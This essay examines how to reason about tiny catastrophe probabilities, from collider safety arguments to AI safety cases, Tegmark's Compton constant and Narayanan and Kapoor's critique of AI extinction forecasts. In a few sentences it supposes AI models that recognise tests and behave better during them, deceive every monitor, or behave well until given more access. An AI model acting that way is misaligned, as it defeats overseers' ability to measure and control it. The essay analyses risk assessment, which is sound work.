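In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

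The chance that a scientific argument contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. If an argument has 30 steps and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

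Before Brookhaven National Laboratory opened a particle collider in 2000, physicists considered whether its collisions might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. One study found that the risk was below two in a billion per year and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent noticed that this doesn't follow, because a risk of two in a billion per year adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. A second group described bounds as weak as about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. The group withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

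Besides these mistakes in interpreting the numbers, the argument itself had a gap. The physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature all the time, and the Earth is still here. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody lives on a destroyed planet, so observers would see a long record of survival even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected the argument and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

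When the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any error pushes the estimate up, because there is hardly any room below that figure. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take such reports at face value, the estimate in the example becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

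Extremely small probability estimates are nearly worthless as statements of overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recalls a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The calculation behind such a number may be right, but nobody can be sure enough that it is free of mistakes to justify a figure that small for the overall risk.

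A second, independent argument for safety adds far more confidence than a lower probability estimate from the first. Mangano and a colleague, Steven Giddings, did this well in their study of whether the collider might create a dangerous black hole, giving three arguments that would all have to fail for there to be any danger. They first argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, a stable one should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

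### Applying the formula to AI

Suppose a company estimates in its safety case that a new model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious incident. Outside reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, perhaps because the model recognised the tests and behaved better during them. If the argument is flawed, they estimate the risk at 4%. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2%, plus a negligible amount for the possibility that the argument is sound. This is about 200 times the company's estimate.

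Further work of the same kind would hardly lower the total risk, which would still be 0.2% if the company reduced its calculated risk to one in a million. If the reviewers instead looked hard for flaws, found none, and halved their 5% estimate, the total would also halve. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk while a second team tries to show that the danger is real.

The correction matters much less for a forecast that is already high. If a forecaster estimates the risk at 13%, with a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 30% risk if it is, the total risk is 13.9%. A board that would accept 13% would probably accept 13.9%.

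It is also hard to argue that a probability estimate for AI is unlikely to be flawed. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into faults of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was faulty because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth. The Trinity physicists had a well-tested theory of how nuclei and radiation behave, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI system much more capable than today's would do.

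This is the main difficulty with a proposal that Tegmark made in 2025. He wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI system. To do so, a company would have to assume:

- a definition of losing control that somebody could apply to real events
- a model that connects things the company can measure now, such as how often a monitor catches misbehaviour, with the loss of control
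- that the connection will still hold for systems more capable than any it has tested
- some degree of independence between its safeguards.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can by itself greatly change the estimate. If three safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance of something that defeats all three at once, such as a system that has learned to deceive every monitor, the chance that all three fail rises to just over 2%.

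A published calculation would still be useful, because critics could see which assumption they reject. A low result should reassure people only as far as they trust the assumptions, but a high one deserves attention even from people who half distrust it. For example, someone might put the risk at 1% without the calculation, which puts it at 30%. If they think the calculation has a 50% chance of being sound, they should raise their estimate to 15.5%. If they give it only a 1% chance, they should raise their estimate to about 1.3%.

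The 1946 report is a better example for companies to follow than the Compton constant. It identified what would have to happen for the fire to spread and showed that this could not happen even under pessimistic assumptions. A company can sometimes do the same for a narrow danger, for example by showing that a model fails at an essential step of an attack even with expert help.

### The case against extinction probabilities

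Many people would give very little weight to estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of such an estimate in three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Forecasters have no suitable reference class for estimating whether anybody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these cases are little help with either estimate.

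Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Researchers also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing a human-level system would need, but those estimates don't help predict whether people could control it.

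Only personal judgement remains, and these judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

Track records are little help in deciding whose estimates of very small probabilities to trust, because comparing them would take too many questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1%. Being 95% sure that the first would get the better score would take about a trillion questions with the Brier score, or a hundred million with a logarithmic score. ForecastBench has about 13,000 questions a year, so reaching even a hundred million would take some 7,700 years.

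Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others.

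That claim is as much about politics as probability. A government that stops companies from publishing their models' weights restricts people who did nothing wrong, and it owes them reasons they could accept. A skilled forecaster's estimate of 3% is a poor reason if the forecaster can't explain it. The argument applies less to a board deciding about its own product, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these forecasts may help companies.

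### The judgement that remains without a number

A member of Metaculus's staff replied that people who refuse to state a probability are still relying on one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. That is a bold causal forecast, but without a number nobody can tell how large an increase they expect. A reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident about this if the risk is so hard to estimate.

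A government that rejects a policy because nobody can estimate the risk is still relying on an implicit estimate. Suppose the policy would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. On cost alone, rejecting it makes sense only if the chance of disaster without the policy is below 0.2%. The government may have other good reasons to reject it, such as unfairness.

Numerical estimates also let people find mistakes that words like "negligible" and "more worried" would hide. An example in the reply from Metaculus contains such a mistake, apparently by accident. Someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures can't all be right, because the futures with an attack already contribute 1% ×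 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total.

But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and the reply's evidence of accuracy comes from a much easier kind of question. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it began. Those estimates were more useful than President Biden's statement in late January that an invasion was a "distinct possibility". They show little about the accuracy of extinction forecasts, though, because forecasters can learn from many past invasions but have no past human extinction to learn from.

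Another reader of the essay raised a problem that matters more for decisions, which is that it is unclear what precautions people assume when they estimate the risk from AI. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody does anything, then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. Two forecasters who agree completely about what a law would achieve may still put the risk at 1% and 10%, because one expects governments to act in time and the other doesn't.

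Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't base a costly law on whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. But their argument is a much weaker reason to do without estimates, and it doesn't support the view that the risk is small.

### How far the criticism reaches

Most forecasts that a board or a government might request are about nearer and smaller events.

| Forecast | Similar past cases | Can anyone check it? | Force of the criticism |
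|---|---|---|---|
| A named rival launches a model this month | Many | Within a month | Very weak |
| A model reaches a given score on a test within a year | Several, though scores can jump | Within a year | Weak |
| A frontier model causes $100 million of damage within a year | Some cyberattacks by people, few by AI | Yes, but one year says little about a rare event | Moderate |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | None | No | Strong |

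Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts like those in the second row, and think that skill at them carries over to later forecasts of the same kind. But they worry that the outcome that can be checked may not be the one that matters. For example, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that estimate because the question defines a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they don't think it means much for policy.

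The third row is the hardest to judge. Forecasters can split such a risk into steps, as they did for biological risk, but they can test only some of those steps. The resulting rough estimate can still show which step deserves more study, but it shouldn't decide a close choice between two options with serious downsides.

The claim that forecasters overestimate AI should be assessed separately for each step on the path to disaster. General forecasters have mostly guessed too low on the first steps, such as AI test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting inflated estimates concern the final step, from capable AI to disaster, where there is no record to check the estimates against.

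### Ways to decide without a reliable probability

A company that releases a model in stages can count failures instead of predicting them. If n organisations use the model for a week and none has a serious failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the weekly failure rate per organisation is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 organisations. This method works for failures that appear early, stay small and are noticed. It would not have worked for the Trinity nuclear test, because the first test carried all of the feared risk, and it works badly for a model that behaves well until it has more access.

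Reversible steps can reduce a risk even when nobody knows its size. Suppose a model's risk is spread evenly over a year and the company would recognise the danger after three months. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can then withdraw it and remove three-quarters of the risk, whether the total was 0.4% or 8%. If the company has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, and all of the risk remains. Reversibility helps little when a disaster comes without warning.

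Safety margins protect against errors of roughly the size that people expect. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test, planning for the top of the predicted range, 8 megatons, would not have covered the actual yield of 15 megatons, but planning for three times the middle of the range, 18 megatons, would have. Engineers can choose a sensible safety factor when they know how wrong their past estimates have been. AI developers have less evidence of this kind. The best score on one hard programming test rose fivefold with a single release, so a threefold margin would have been too small.

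Agreeing on an acceptable risk before anyone has a result to defend also helps. Kent wants this for physics experiments, with serious research long beforehand and experts who have no stake in going ahead. He calculates that, to be consistent with radiation safety rules, the risk of global catastrophe could be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations. No argument about a new technology could justify that much confidence, because the chance of a flaw in the argument would be far larger. A limit that people can't show they have met will either block every project or be ignored. AI companies avoid this problem by tying their capability thresholds to test results, but they set those thresholds themselves.

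### When the size of the risk changes the choice

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Whether a precaution meets this standard depends on its cost. Suppose a serious incident would cost $1 billion, and forecasters estimate its probability at anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The board is considering two precautions, a $200,000 outside security review and a $20 million delay. For simplicity, assume each would halve the risk.

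| Risk without the precaution | Expected damage avoided | Review for $200,000 | Delay for $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500,000 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 1% | $5 million | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 10% | $50 million | Worth it | Worth it |

The delay for a review is justified only if the risk is above 4%, so the board needs to know whether the risk exceeds that threshold, but it doesn't need a precise probability. Both forecasters' estimates are above 4%, so the board can stop arguing about which one is right and should pay for the review.

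If forecasters can't tell the board even that, averaging their estimates won't settle whether to delay, because the result depends on the weights. Equal weights give an average risk of 3.7%, just too low to justify the delay. Weighting the highest estimate at 40% and the others at 30% each gives 4.3%, which is just high enough. The board could instead choose the option whose worst mistake costs least. Delaying when the risk is 0.1% wastes $19.5 million, while not delaying when it is 10% loses $30 million, so this rule favours the delay. But it gives whoever sets the highest estimate a lot of influence over the decision. If that estimate were 7%, not delaying would lose at most $15 million and the rule would favour release.

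A rule that accepts only policies that help when the risk is negligible would reject this delay even if the risk were 10%. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also asked whether policies should also work if the risk is high. A government that takes both requirements seriously could adopt the less burdensome precautions now and prepare the more burdensome ones, so that it can introduce them quickly if the evidence of risk gets stronger.

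With larger stakes, the choice may again not depend on the probability. If the incident would cost $100 billion, the delay is worth $20 million at any risk above 0.04%, which covers the whole range. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite. The reasoning also assumes that the delay lowers the risk. If delaying lets a less careful rival take the lead, it could raise the risk instead, and the large stakes would then be a reason not to delay. When so much is at stake, the board should worry less about whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% than about whether a delay would raise or lower it.
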